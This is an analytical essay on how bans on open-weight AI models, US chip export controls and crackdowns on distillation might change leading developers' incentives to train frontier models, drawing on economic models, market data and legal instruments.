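Under the ban, not training the upgrade costs the company $0.88 billion of profit, which the managers choose to give up. Without the ban, not training it would cost only $0.40 billion, but the company would make a loss and go bankrupt. The managers therefore train the upgrade, even though they think it is dangerous.

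*Competition and Innovation* (Aghion, Bloom and colleagues, 2005) describes a 1983 model by Hart in which managers care more about keeping their firm alive, and so keeping their jobs, than about profit. In the model, stronger competition makes these managers work harder to cut costs because it raises the risk of bankruptcy. In an earlier version of the paper, Aghion and colleagues also predicted that firms under pressure from debt may innovate more, especially where competition is weak, and found that British firms' patents fitted this prediction.

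The result depends on the company running out of money. With $0.28 billion in the bank, or investors willing to cover the loss, it could skip the upgrade without the ban as well. The result also depends on how much money the managers would give up to skip it. If they would give up at most $0.5 billion, they would upgrade under the ban, and the ban would only have made the upgrade more profitable.

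### Would customers really leave?

In both examples, every customer abandons the $16 closed model as soon as a free model worth $18 appears. Real customers may hesitate, because they have to run the free model or pay someone to run it, connect it to their other software, and manage without the developer's support.

Suppose all this makes the free model worth $4 a day less to each customer. The new open model is then worth $14, less than the closed model they already have, so the company keeps its customers without upgrading. The ban raises both companies' revenue, but the gain from upgrading is $2.88 billion with or without it, so a company that cares only about profit trains the $2.6 billion upgrade either way. The cautious company earns $1.68 billion without the upgrade, enough to cover its fixed costs, so it holds back either way.

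Stratechery's *Who's Afraid of Chinese Models?*, by the technology analyst Ben Thompson, is mainly about the cost of running a free model. A company that downloads the weights avoids the cost of research and development, but it still needs chips and electricity for every answer. Taylor left out these running costs. They cancel out of the comparison if open and closed models cost the same to run, but an open model is a weaker competitor if it costs more to run for the same quality of answer. Thompson thinks Chinese models probably do cost more to run. In his view, they only seem cheaper because OpenAI and Anthropic are short of computing capacity and charge far more than they otherwise would.

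The prices customers pay partly support Thompson. Kimi K3's output costs half as much per token as GPT-5.6 Sol's. But K3 uses more tokens to reach an answer, and Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, reports that running a standard set of tests cost only 29% less on K3 than on Sol. K3 also produced tokens at less than half Sol's speed. Thompson wrote that K3's heavy token use made its price advantage "moot", but 29% is still a real saving. None of these figures measures what the models cost their developers to run. Running a popular model does take a lot of capacity. Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after it unveiled K3 because demand had overwhelmed its computers, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*.

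Taboga, an economist at the Bank of Italy, adds that customers usually buy a complete service. Besides the weights, it includes software that lets the model use tools, access to current information, reliable servers and a contract with someone they can hold liable. Taboga cites a study of the OpenRouter marketplace in which closed models handled about 80% of tokens in mid-2025, even though they cost about six times as much as open models that performed about 90% as well. However, customers' reluctance to switch has limits. By July 2026, the closed models of the four leading US developers handled only 23% of OpenRouter's traffic, although the two figures aren't directly comparable.

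Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, measured how fast customers switch models by tracking the weekly revenue of models on OpenRouter from 2024 to 2026. A typical frontier model lost half of its share of revenue within 12 weeks of its launch period and 96% within a year. Newer models from other companies took about four fifths of the lost share. A frontier model's share of programming work halved in nine weeks and its share of role-play in seven months, but its share of translation didn't decline.

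This comes close to Taylor's assumption that a company which stops upgrading loses its income, but a model can lose market share without losing revenue. OpenRouter's revenue grew about twelvefold during a typical frontier model's first year, so the median frontier model still on sale after a year earned almost as much as before. Zhang and colleagues calculate that this model would have earned 67 to 78% less in a market growing only as fast as the largest developers' revenue. OpenRouter also attracts customers who can switch easily, while large companies with long contracts probably switch more slowly. Closed models took some of the lost share, so a ban on open-weight models would prevent only part of the loss.

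Whether a ban on using open-weight models encourages or discourages the next training run in Taylor's model therefore depends on four things:

- **How good the open model will become.** If it never overtakes the closed model already on sale, a ban doesn't affect the gain from upgrading.
- **How readily customers would switch.** In the example, a ban has no effect on the gain if customers value the free model at least $2 a day less than its quality suggests.
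- **What other closed developers offer.** If a rival will release a closed model worth $18 on day 120, the gain is $2.40 billion with or without the ban. This probably matters most for American policy, given how close together the American developers are.
- **Whether the developer wants to hold back and can afford to.** If it wants to but can't survive without upgrading, a ban can prevent a training run. If it cares only about profit, a ban can only make the run more attractive.

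### Do open weights deter investment?

Dean Ball made the argument behind the first worked example in a post on X on July 17, 2026, the day after Kimi K3's launch (reproduced in full in onusoz, 2026). Ball heads strategic futures at OpenAI and earlier helped draft the Trump administration's AI action plan. He called open-weight models "inherently decelerationist" and wrote that they "deter further AI capex", meaning spending on data centres and other equipment. By his reasoning, investors won't pay billions for the next frontier model if a free one will soon match it.

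Ball later explained that by "decelerationist" he meant slowing the development of new models. According to *The Cheap Model That Is Hampering AI Development* (Chizhik, 2026), Ball accepted that open models spread existing AI about as fast as closed ones. Neil Chilson, formerly of the US Federal Trade Commission, replied that putting AI to use is also a kind of acceleration. His objection to the word is reasonable, but it doesn't contradict the effect on training runs.

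Ball's employer competes with open models, which is a reason to check his argument but doesn't make it wrong. Part of his post weakens it, because he found K3 "very token hungry" and doubted that it was cheap to run. If he is right about the cost, K3 will take fewer customers from closed developers and deter less investment.

A month earlier, in a passage quoted by Willison (2026), Ball wrote that a new model has only a few months to recover its training costs before competition reduces margins, and that every week of delay is "eating into the narrow window". He was criticising government limits on access to new models, but the same reasoning applies to a developer's own safety tests. If a company that cares only about profit trains the $2.0 billion upgrade from the second example, each day of delay in the first 120 days costs it $8 million. If the open model improves, the upgrade adds $0.40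 billion to profit, which 50 days of testing would use up. Under the ban, it adds $0.88 billion, enough for 110 days. As in the earlier example of a delayed follower, less competition leaves more time for testing.

Nathan Lambert, who develops and writes about open models, agrees with Ball about the direction of the effect. In Interconnects' *Kimi K3*, he describes two ways open models slow the leading developers. They reduce closed developers' profit margins, leaving them less money to reinvest in new models. They also make investors expect lower long-run profits, so the developers raise less in future funding rounds.

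Both effects concern whether a developer can pay for a run, even a profitable one, so they are separate from the gain in Taylor's model. Less profit to reinvest may be the larger effect. In the first example, the improved open model reduces the gain from upgrading by $0.48 billion but the upgraded company's total revenue by $1.92 billion. That loss would matter much more to a developer that has to fund its next run from its own earnings than to one that can easily borrow or sell shares.

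Market prices give a rough test of the effect on valuations. OpenAI and Anthropic had no publicly traded shares in July 2026, but traders on cryptocurrency exchanges bet on their future share prices. Taboga found that these contracts fell by 5.0% for OpenAI and 1.8% for Anthropic between July 15 and 17, when K3 came out. The Nasdaq 100 index fell 3.1% over the same days, so Anthropic did better than the average large technology company. The contracts are thinly traded, and the period also included company earnings reports and an escalation of the war between the United States and Iran. Even if K3 caused all of OpenAI's fall, the company would have to sell only about 5% more shares to raise the same amount.

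The largest losses were at other Chinese developers of open-weight models. Shares in Zhipu, which trades as Z.ai, fell 35%, and those of MiniMax fell 17%. Taboga attributes these losses to the companies selling much the same thing as Moonshot and having few other products or services to protect them. Alibaba and Tencent, which also develop open models but have other large businesses, lost only about 1%.

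Lambert also expects the effect to be limited, and doesn't think it will stop OpenAI and Anthropic from being among the world's most valuable companies. He welcomes the slowdown because it gives people more time to deal with new capabilities and leaves a few developers with less power. Someone who accepts Ball's economics but worries about risky training runs could therefore see the slowdown as an argument against a ban.

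### Can developers make money from something else?

*Open Models, Closed Minds* (Stout, 2026) disputes the claim that free models deter investment. When competing products become nearly interchangeable, profits can move to whatever customers buy alongside them. Linux, a free operating system that does many of the same things as Windows and macOS, became the basis of Android and of much of the cloud computing business. Companies that earn money from phones or servers have a reason to pay for improvements to software they give away.

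The comparison works best for companies with something else to sell. Google could train better models to support its search engine and cloud services even if it earned little from the models directly. A company that mainly sells access to its models has fewer ways to recover the cost. Taboga compares open models with Linux and concludes that free software moved profits around the industry without eliminating them, though firms whose main product became free could still lose heavily. The Linux comparison is a weak guide to who would pay for frontier models, because Linux grew out of volunteers' work and frontier models require expensive training runs.

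Stout also argues that Ball contradicts himself. If customers value frontier models, Stout reasons, they will keep paying for them and free substitutes pose little threat; if customers switch, the models weren't worth the price. But both parts of Ball's claim can be true, because customers can value a frontier model that still loses money. In the first worked example, customers will still pay $6 a day for the upgrade after the better free model appears, but that doesn't bring in enough to cover the upgrade's $2.6 billion cost.

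Thompson explains how leading developers could stay profitable even if customers treated all models as interchangeable. He imagines three suppliers of a commodity, each able to produce ten units. A's cost is $10 a unit, B's is $15 and C's is $20. At a price of $20, customers want 25 units. C has to produce five of them, so the price can't fall below C's cost. A makes a profit of $100, B makes $50 and C makes nothing.

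Stratechery argues that Anthropic and OpenAI probably resemble supplier A. They reach each level of capability months before their rivals, and they can use that time and their best models to reduce the cost of running models at that level. A training run can then pay for itself even if customers won't pay more for a better model. If a run helped supplier B reduce its cost to $10 a unit, B's profit would double. But this is a reason to train more efficient models, which may not be larger or riskier.

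Thompson also expects customers' use of AI to grow much faster than training costs, which would let developers accept lower prices and make up the difference in volume. In Taylor's model, this growth means more customers, and about 8% more would make the $2.6 billion upgrade break even without a ban. Free models could contribute to that growth by getting more people used to AI, although those people won't necessarily become customers of a closed developer.

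### Cheaper training and optimistic founders

Taylor noted that her model leaves out the help an open model gives to other developers. They can study it, reuse parts of its design or train on its answers, which makes their own next model cheaper. If the open release reduced the cost of the $2.6 billion upgrade by just 8%, the upgrade would break even despite losing some revenue to the same release.

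Some evidence suggests that openness speeds up progress. *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress* (2026) compares periods when participants could see the best solution so far with periods when they couldn't. The open periods produced about 2.3 times as many new records, mainly because participants made small improvements to each other's work. But the number of records doesn't measure how far the frontier moved, because many small improvements may add up to less than one large one.

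A leader may not benefit much. Moonshot says that changes in design, training and data made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient to train as its predecessor, Kimi K2. A leader that could adopt a fraction of this would save far more than 8%, unless it already had equally good methods. Followers have more to learn. Thinking Machines, an American company with an open-weight model, relied on Chinese models to start its reinforcement learning, according to Thompson. Cheaper training may therefore increase the number of companies close behind the leader more than it helps make the leader's next run profitable.

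Taylor's calculation also assumes that developers judge their prospects correctly. Most founders of AI companies are unusually confident that they will succeed, since less confident people would have chosen a safer career. In the first example, a founder who thinks customers will value the upgrade at $25 a day instead of $24 expects a gain of $2.76 billion and starts the $2.6 billion run. Free competition would discourage such a founder only after some losses, or when investors refuse to pay for another attempt. Until then, the fear of falling behind the free model could make the founder train sooner.

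### Competition and innovation in other industries

Economists disagreed about whether competition encourages innovation long before AI companies existed. Kenneth Arrow argued in 1962 that a monopolist gains less from an invention than an inventor who sells to a competitive industry, because the invention partly replaces profit the monopolist already makes. Economists call this the replacement effect.

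Suppose customers buy 100 − *p* units of a product at price *p*, and an invention reduces the cost of making each unit from $60 to $50. A monopolist makes the most profit by charging $80 before the invention and $75 after it. Its profit rises from $400 to $625, a gain of $225. In a competitive industry, the price starts at $60 and firms sell 40 units. An inventor can charge them $10 a unit to use the invention and earn $400.

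A free open model that only matches the leader's current one makes the market for that level of AI competitive. In Taylor's model, this doesn't affect the gain from upgrading, because the number of customers never changes. In Arrow's, the lower price brings in more customers, and the inventor earns something from each of them. A free model could therefore make an upgrade more profitable if it attracted many new users who would then pay for something better. This argument weakens once the free model is better than the leader's current one, because the upgrade then offers less of an improvement over what is free.

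Arrow's result is also about making an existing product more cheaply, while a new frontier model is usually a better product. *Product Innovation Incentives* shows that the ranking can reverse when the new product has higher quality. A firm that also sells the old product can then have more reason to introduce the new one than a firm that has to compete against the old one. A likely reason is that a firm selling both can set their prices together to keep the old product from undercutting the new one, which a developer competing with a free model can't do.

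Aghion and colleagues combine the two sides of the argument. In their model, two firms compete in each industry, and each innovation moves a firm one step forward. When competition is strong, firms that are level earn little, so they have a lot to gain by pulling ahead. Aghion and colleagues call this the escape-competition effect. But strong competition also reduces the profit a firm that is behind can expect from catching up, so that firm invests less. This is the Schumpeterian effect, after the economist Joseph Schumpeter.

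"Competition and Innovation: An Inverted-U Relationship" examined 311 companies listed on the London Stock Exchange, in 17 industries, between 1973 and 1994. It measured innovation by patents, weighted by how often later patents cited them, and competition by how low companies' profit margins were. Innovation first rose with competition and then fell, peaking near the middle of the range, where profits were about 5% of sales. Because innovation can also affect competition, the paper used privatisations, European trade reforms and decisions by the British competition authority as outside causes of changes in competition, and found the same pattern.

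The model also includes copying, which lets a follower catch up at some rate *h* even if it spends nothing on research. Firms that are level innovate at a rate of √(*h*² + 2Δπ) − *h*, where π is the profit of a firm that is ahead and Δ measures competition, from 0.5 at its weakest to 1 at its strongest. With π at 0.48 and *h* at 0.2, moving from the weakest competition to the strongest raises the rate for level firms from 0.52 to 0.80 and lowers the rate for a follower from 0.41 to 0.28. If copying then becomes three times as fast, the rate for level firms drops back to 0.55, because a lead is shorter and therefore worth less.

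Open-weight models can strengthen competition by giving customers another choice, and they can speed up copying by making it easier for other developers to catch up. This suggests that, when leading developers are nearly level, different government measures could have opposite effects on their incentive to do larger training runs. A ban on using rivals' models would weaken competition and give developers less reason to pull ahead. Action against distillation would slow copying and make a lead more valuable, so it could encourage larger training runs.

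The Aghion and colleagues result applies only loosely to AI. British manufacturers' patents differ greatly from frontier training runs, and in the paper's economic model, a firm that is already ahead never innovates because its follower would immediately copy its previous technology. AI leaders clearly keep training new models when they are ahead. The result is more useful as a warning against assuming that less competition always reduces, or always increases, investment in the next model.

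## Have chip controls and action against distillation slowed the followers?

A measure changes a leader's incentives through the leader's followers only if it delays those followers. The United States has restricted China's access to advanced AI chips since 2022, and OpenAI and Anthropic stepped up their action against distillation in September 2026. The clearest sign of a delay so far is one late model, GLM-5.5 from Z.ai. In December 2026, Chinese open-weight models were about as close to the frontier on general tests as they had been a year earlier.

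### Four years of chip rules

The October 2022 export controls from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) covered the A100 and H100, then Nvidia's best chips for AI. Nvidia then introduced the A800 and H800, which fell outside the limits because they exchanged data with other chips more slowly. A year later, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) tightened the limits to cover these versions too. The rule's stated purpose was to keep China from obtaining technology to modernise its armed forces.

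The year in between had lasting effects. DeepSeek's technical report for V3, released in December 2024, lists 2,048 H800s as the model's hardware. A control can take years to show its full effect because developers keep using the chips they already have.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added further controls in December 2024, including on the fast memory that AI chips need. In January 2025, its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, extended licensing to most of the world. Close allies would have faced few limits, while China and other countries under a US arms embargo would have remained shut out. Each remaining country would have had a quota, which Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* put at roughly 50,000 high-end chips, or twice that with an agreement between governments. The rule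 also covered the weights of some advanced closed models. In May 2025, under the Trump administration, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule.

Policy on direct sales to China then loosened. Until January 2026, BIS reviewed applications to sell advanced chips there under a "presumption of denial", meaning that it would normally refuse. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced this with case-by-case review for Nvidia's H200 and chips of similar or lower performance. The exporter must show that:

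- American customers will not have to wait longer for their own orders
- total shipments of the chip to China and Macau will be at most half of those to customers in the United States
- an independent American laboratory has tested the chips
- the buyer will screen anyone who uses them remotely.

The second condition allows large sales. If Nvidia shipped a million H200s to American customers, up to 500,000 could go to China, ten times the quota that the AI Diffusion Rule would have given most countries. But BIS can still refuse any licence application.

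The January rule kept the presumption of denial for Chinese companies buying chips for use outside China, but they could rent the same chips abroad without a licence. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* attributes this to advice BIS gave in 2009 and 2014 that selling computing power over a network was not an export, because no hardware or software changed hands. Chinese developers made heavy use of this. The Information reported that Nvidia chips in other countries were crucial to the development of Kimi K3, according to a summary in KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026).

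### The rule on rented chips

Since November 19, 2026, a rule has restricted these rentals at data centres that provide Chinese companies with more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is the number of operations it can carry out per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works with. An H100 can carry out about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or about 15,800.

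| Nvidia chip | TPP of one chip | Number of chips that reaches 12,000,000 TPP |
|---|---|---|
| H20, a weaker chip designed for China | about 2,400 | about 5,070 |
| H100 or H200 | about 15,800 | about 760 |
| B200, a newer chip | about 36,000 | about 330 |

A licence is needed to supply the chips, not to rent them out. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers an advanced chip needs a licence if they know it will go into a data centre above the threshold. The relevant customers are companies that have their headquarters, or whose ultimate parent has its headquarters, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, so a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore counts as Chinese.

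The rule also covers a change of use after the original sale. If several data centres share work over a network as a single system, their computing power counts together, so a developer can't avoid the limit by splitting a training run between them.

Data centres that already served such customers above the threshold have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a licence. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions". This threat is serious for companies that need each new generation of Nvidia chips, but less so for those that have finished building.

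BIS also began requiring licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a higher risk that buyers will pass them on. American companies with data centres there are exempt if the exporter files regular reports. A second exemption covers the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*).

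The stated purpose of the chip controls has changed since 2023. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) quotes a passage that presents the new restrictions as a way to hinder Chinese companies' use of American chips "to train advanced SI models" (SI stands for super intelligence). The chairman of the Select Committee on the CCP said the rule would "help protect America's lead in the AI race" (*Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026).

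The threshold is low enough to rule out a frontier training run. A cluster at the threshold of 12,000,000 TPP can carry out 750,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second, and a training run might use 40% of that. At that rate, training Kimi K2.5 would take about seven and a half months and training GPT-5 about seven years, based on Epoch AI's estimates of the computation each required. DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s had about 2.7 times the computing power the threshold allows.

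But much of a follower's other work doesn't need one large cluster. A developer can use small, separate groups of chips to answer customers' questions or generate practice answers for reinforcement learning. It could rent 700 H100s at each of ten unconnected data centres, although other Chinese customers at the same site may count towards its limit. The rule should therefore restrict the largest training runs more than the work that follows them.

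### How distillation saves computing power

A language model's initial training needs far more text than a developer could collect from a rival's service. Distillation is more useful in the later stages, when the model learns to reason through problems, write software and use tools.

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts the same problem many times and learns from the attempts that succeed. If a follower's model solves a hard problem once in 200 attempts, the follower pays to run all 200 to get one useful example. If a leader's model solves the same problem half the time, the follower can instead buy a worked solution for the price of about two answers.

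These answers are cheap compared with a training run. In September 2026, Anthropic linked more than 23 million exchanges with its Claude models to Moonshot, according to *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026). If each answer contained 2,000 tokens at Fable 5's price, the whole set would cost $2.3 million. The most valuable part of an answer is the model's reasoning, because a follower's model can learn from it how to reach a solution. Leading developers usually hide or summarise this reasoning, so distillers look for ways to extract it.

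A follower that uses distillation still has to carry out its own initial training, and a model that mainly imitates another will struggle to overtake it. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) divides the abilities of Chinese models into "homegrown" ones, which come from domestic chips, researchers and data, and those that come from the United States through routes such as distillation, smuggled chips and espionage.

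How much a follower relies on copying matters to a leader considering a pause. If a follower is four months behind but relies heavily on answers from the leader's models, it will have less to copy once the leader stops, and might need much longer than four months to catch up. If its progress is mainly homegrown, four months is a better estimate.

### Attempts to block it

In February 2026, Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of running distillation campaigns that exchanged about 16 million messages with Claude through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That is an average of fewer than 700 messages per account, which helps explain why limits on individual accounts were not enough.

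The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy responded with a memo on April 23. The office promised to help American developers share information and detect unauthorised extraction, and to work with them to hold those responsible to account, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Seeks to Halt US AI Model 'Exploitation' by Chinese Rivals* (2026). The accusations against Moonshot over K3 followed in July. Anthropic then published its figure of 23 million exchanges in September, and OpenAI claimed that users linked to Moonshot had tried to extract its models' reasoning.

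Anthropic and OpenAI compete with the companies they accuse, and outsiders can't inspect the account records behind the allegations. The number of exchanges also doesn't show how much a model learned from them. But a person familiar with Moonshot told Reuters that safeguards against distillation had slowed the company's work, which makes the accusations more credible.

Anthropic described its new safeguards in October. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, summarises them:

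- Users can no longer edit the earlier part of a conversation in ways that help them extract reasoning.
- Older Claude models can't see the reasoning of newer ones.
- A two-stage detector looks for bulk extraction of a model's abilities.
- Anthropic gradually reduces suspicious users' quotas, closes accounts and charges for some malicious requests even if they return nothing useful.

Anthropic said these measures cut the reasoning that users could extract by 90 to 99%. It put the detector's false-positive rate below 0.1%. If that rate applies to accounts, the detector could wrongly flag up to 1,000 of every million legitimate ones. Anthropic also acknowledged that the measures reduced its revenue, disrupted some genuine customers and required a lot of engineering work.

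Some safeguards against distillation make answers worse instead of refusing requests. KIberblick reports that OpenAI and Anthropic give poorer answers to suspicious requests or send them to weaker models. Chinese researchers also suspect that the answers contain watermarks, hidden patterns that could show where a model's training data came from.

Followers have responded by looking for other sources. Constantin reports that Moonshot has started to distil Google's and Meta's models. The Information's *Google's Gemini Becomes Hottest Distillation Target in China After Rivals Crack Down* describes many Chinese companies making the same switch. Followers can also buy records of other people's conversations with a model. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, considers this harder to stop than direct extraction, because the developer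 sees only an ordinary customer.

Each developer also has a reason to leave blocking distillation to others. A company that blocks it pays for the safeguards, loses revenue from distillers and may lose customers to companies that don't, while every leader benefits if the followers slow down. Anthropic has asked other American developers and cloud companies to adopt similar defences, since distillers will otherwise move to the least protected service.

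### A late model and a forecast

Reuters reported the first evidence of delays on November 26, 2026, in an article that The Business Times republished as *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters, in November. Two people familiar with the matter said it missed that date, and one of them said that better safeguards against distillation were partly responsible. Z.ai then hoped to finish by the end of the year, but the same person thought the new chip rule could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later.

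Moonshot usually leaves six months between major releases. People familiar with the company said it expected that gap to grow to 12 months or more if it lost all its overseas computing power. Kimi K4 would then come out around the middle of 2027.

All these sources were anonymous, and Z.ai and Moonshot didn't immediately comment. People close to a company may know its plans, but they may also want to explain a missed deadline or lower investors' expectations. Moonshot's figure is also a worst-case forecast. The rule still allows the company to rent chips below the threshold, and data centres can apply for licences to provide more.

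By a simple calculation, the forecast assumes that Moonshot would lose at least half of its chips. If every stage of its six-month cycle depended on computing power, losing half would double the cycle to 12 months. If only two of the six months did, those two would have to become eight, which would require losing three quarters of its chips. Either loss seems possible for a company that trains mainly on rented chips abroad.

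If a follower doubled the time between its releases, its average distance from the frontier would grow, but by less than double. Suppose each new Kimi model is three months behind when it comes out, and the gap then grows until the next one. With a release every six months, the gap ranges from three to nine months and averages six. With a release every 12 months, it ranges from three to 15 and averages nine. The leader would gain three months on average, or more if each new model also arrived further behind. It would gain less if DeepSeek, Z.ai or another follower released a good model in the meantime.

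In October, DeepSeek researchers estimated that Chinese models, then three to six months behind American ones, could fall nine months behind if American developers stopped distillation entirely, KIberblick reports, citing The Information. The switch to Google's models suggests that American developers were still far from stopping it.

The two causes are hard to separate because they came within three months of each other. Still, Z.ai missed a November deadline, and the chip rule took effect only on November 19 and gave existing services another 90 days. The rule can therefore explain little of the delay so far, unless data centres turned Chinese customers away in advance. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* had already reported that the rule was coming. Large models are also often late for ordinary technical reasons.

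Comparing Moonshot and Z.ai in 2027 will provide a better test. Moonshot depends heavily on rented chips, whereas Z.ai has partly switched on a data centre that uses Chinese chips. If chips are the main constraint after February, Moonshot's schedule should slip much more than Z.ai's. If both slip by similar amounts, the action against distillation is the more likely cause. The comparison will be imperfect because Z.ai also seems to depend on some overseas computing power.

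Over four years, the earlier chip controls did not stop Chinese developers from catching up. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese models fell from 9% to 2% in 13 months while the controls were in force. But nobody knows how small the gap would have been without them. The controls may have slowed the followers, while better methods, distillation and rented chips more than offset the delay.

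### Smuggling, efficiency and domestic chips

Some chips reach China despite the rules. US officials suspect Megaspeed, a company in Singapore, of passing Nvidia chips on to China. Johnson cites reports of $12 billion in chip deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia, and says some of the chips may have gone to China. At roughly $40,000 per chip, $12 billion would buy 300,000 chips. If 5% of them reached China, that would be 15,000 chips, about 20 times the number of H100s that a data centre can rent to Chinese companies without a licence.

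Intermediaries could weaken the new rule too, because it depends on what the supplier knows. The Business Times cites a New York Times report that a company called Speedmatrix operated Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data centre for Alibaba. A chip exporter that sees only the intermediary's name may not know who the real customer is. The rule is meant to prevent this by requiring suppliers to check for indirect Chinese ownership or control, and the new licences for Malaysia and Singapore also let BIS check.

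Moonshot is looking for more capacity in Europe. The rule applies to data centres anywhere, but European capacity could still bring in more chips below the threshold. Data centres in Asia have already approached American clients to take over capacity that Chinese companies give up, according to another Business Times report. If leading American developers rent those chips, the rule will give them more computing power as well as a longer lead.

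Chinese developers also try to do more with the chips they have. On November 23, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters. Z.ai says a new design lets the model match others with 2 to 3 trillion parameters. If so, it needs a quarter to three eighths as much memory for its weights as those models, which makes it cheaper to run. But Constantin describes GLM-5.4 as a stopgap while GLM-5.5 is late. An efficiency gain narrows the gap only if the leaders don't already have it and don't soon copy it.

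The other way to adapt is to replace American chips. Z.ai's data centre already uses Chinese ones, and Moonshot plans to approach Chinese chipmakers. An older export control suggests that such efforts can grow. In 2007, the United States introduced the "China Rule", which required licences to export certain goods to military users in China. Liu, Liu, Makarin and Wen found that the rule reduced imports of the controlled goods, but that Chinese firms also did more research and obtained more patents.

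The comparison with AI chips has limits, because patents show effort more clearly than success and advanced chips are unusually difficult to make. The United States also restricts the machines Chinese companies would need to make them, which should slow any replacement. Still, the study shows why a control's effects can change over time, since companies lose their imports at once but research takes years to produce a substitute. A chip control could lengthen the leaders' head start in 2027 and also help create stronger competitors in the 2030s.

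### Did chip shortages encourage open weights?

Some people argue that the chip controls helped cause the surge in free Chinese models. A company trains a model once, but it needs chips for every answer it sells. A developer that can't get enough chips to serve everyone who wants its model can publish the weights, which lets companies with better access to chips run the model for customers around the world. The developer gives up sales it couldn't have made anyway, and gains a reputation and a community of users.

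Moonshot fits this argument. It had to turn away new subscribers after K3's launch, but once it published the weights, American and European companies could run K3 on chips that Moonshot could not freely buy.

But Chinese developers published weights before the controls began. Tsinghua University and Zhipu, now called Z.ai, released GLM-130B in August 2022, two months before the first chip rule. Companies with unrestricted access to chips publish weights too. The French company Mistral released Mistral Large 4 in October 2026, and the American start-up Reflection AI released Beam the same month. Nvidia, which makes AI chips, has invested about $800 million in Reflection.

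These companies are all followers. A follower has fewer paying customers to lose by giving its model away, and more to gain from attention. Some foreign customers also don't want to send their data to a Chinese company, and they can avoid this by running the model themselves. These reasons for releasing weights would apply even if chips were plentiful.

A chip shortage can also push developers away from open weights, because a company that has to pay high prices for scarce chips needs revenue and may earn more by keeping its best model closed and charging more for it. The chip controls therefore probably strengthened the case for releasing open weights, but they are unlikely to have been the main cause, since many Chinese developers had other reasons to do so.

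If the argument is even partly right, the November rule could delay the next strong Chinese model, which would give the leaders longer to earn back the cost of their own. But it could also make that model more likely to be free, which could reduce the leaders' revenue.

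## Can a government ban an open-weight model, and what happened when it controlled a closed one?

Chip rules can delay a follower's next model, but they don't affect weights it has already published. The US government would need other laws to keep Kimi K3 from American customers, and in 2026 it had none written for that purpose. It had far more power over closed models. In June 2026 it required a licence before any foreigner could use two of Anthropic's models, and Anthropic took both off the market the same day.

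A ban can cover publishing, hosting, buying or using a model. Publishing means putting the weights where anyone can download them. Hosting means storing the weights for others to download, as Hugging Face does, or running the model for customers, as cloud companies do. Buying means paying for access or support, and using includes running a downloaded copy on one's own machines. The US government has little power over what a Chinese developer publishes in China, so a ban on Chinese models would have to restrict hosting, buying and use.

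### What American law can reach

| Instrument | What it can restrict | What it leaves alone |
|---|---|---|
| Entity List | Sending American goods, software or technology to a listed company | Downloading, hosting and using that company's models |
| Export controls on software | Sending unpublished software and technology abroad | Software that is already public |
| Emergency-powers order | Payments to and other dealings with foreign companies | "Informational materials", which may include weights |
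| Supply-chain order | Selling, hosting or using technology from a foreign adversary | Anything the order doesn't cover |
| Procurement ban | Purchases and use by government bodies | Private use |
| Official warning | Nothing directly | Everything, though companies may stop anyway |

The Entity List restricts exports to listed firms, so it doesn't stop Americans from using those firms' open-weight models. An American company needs a licence to send a listed firm a chip or unpublished software, but not to download something from it. The Commerce Department listed Z.ai in January 2025, and the company has kept publishing models that Americans can legally run. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* says a listing would effectively cut off American access without a licence. The law doesn't require that, though it may be a fair prediction about cautious companies,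 whose lawyers often avoid listed firms altogether.

The Commerce Department's export rules also exclude published software, meaning software that its owner has made available to the public without restricting further distribution. Free weights on Hugging Face seem to fit this definition. However, the department wrote the exclusion and can narrow it, as it did in 2020 for computer files that let a machine produce a gun. Those files remain under control even after someone posts them online.

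A similar exception for dangerous models would mainly affect American developers such as Meta and Reflection AI. It could also stop an American website from sending copies of K3 abroad. But an American who downloads K3 from a Chinese site is importing it, and export law doesn't cover imports.

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act does cover them. It lets the president restrict dealings with foreign companies after declaring an emergency over a foreign threat. Congress added an exemption for "informational materials", such as books, films and compact discs, and in 1994 extended it to any format. Two federal judges relied partly on this exemption in 2020 when they blocked the first Trump administration's order against TikTok. It is unsettled whether the exemption covers model weights, because a file of weights is a finished work that anyone can copy, like a book, but people want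 it for the tasks it can perform.

The exemption limits the president, not Congress. In 2024, Congress passed a law that barred app stores and hosting companies from carrying TikTok while its Chinese parent company controlled it, and the Supreme Court upheld the law against a free-speech challenge. Congress could try the same approach with Chinese models.

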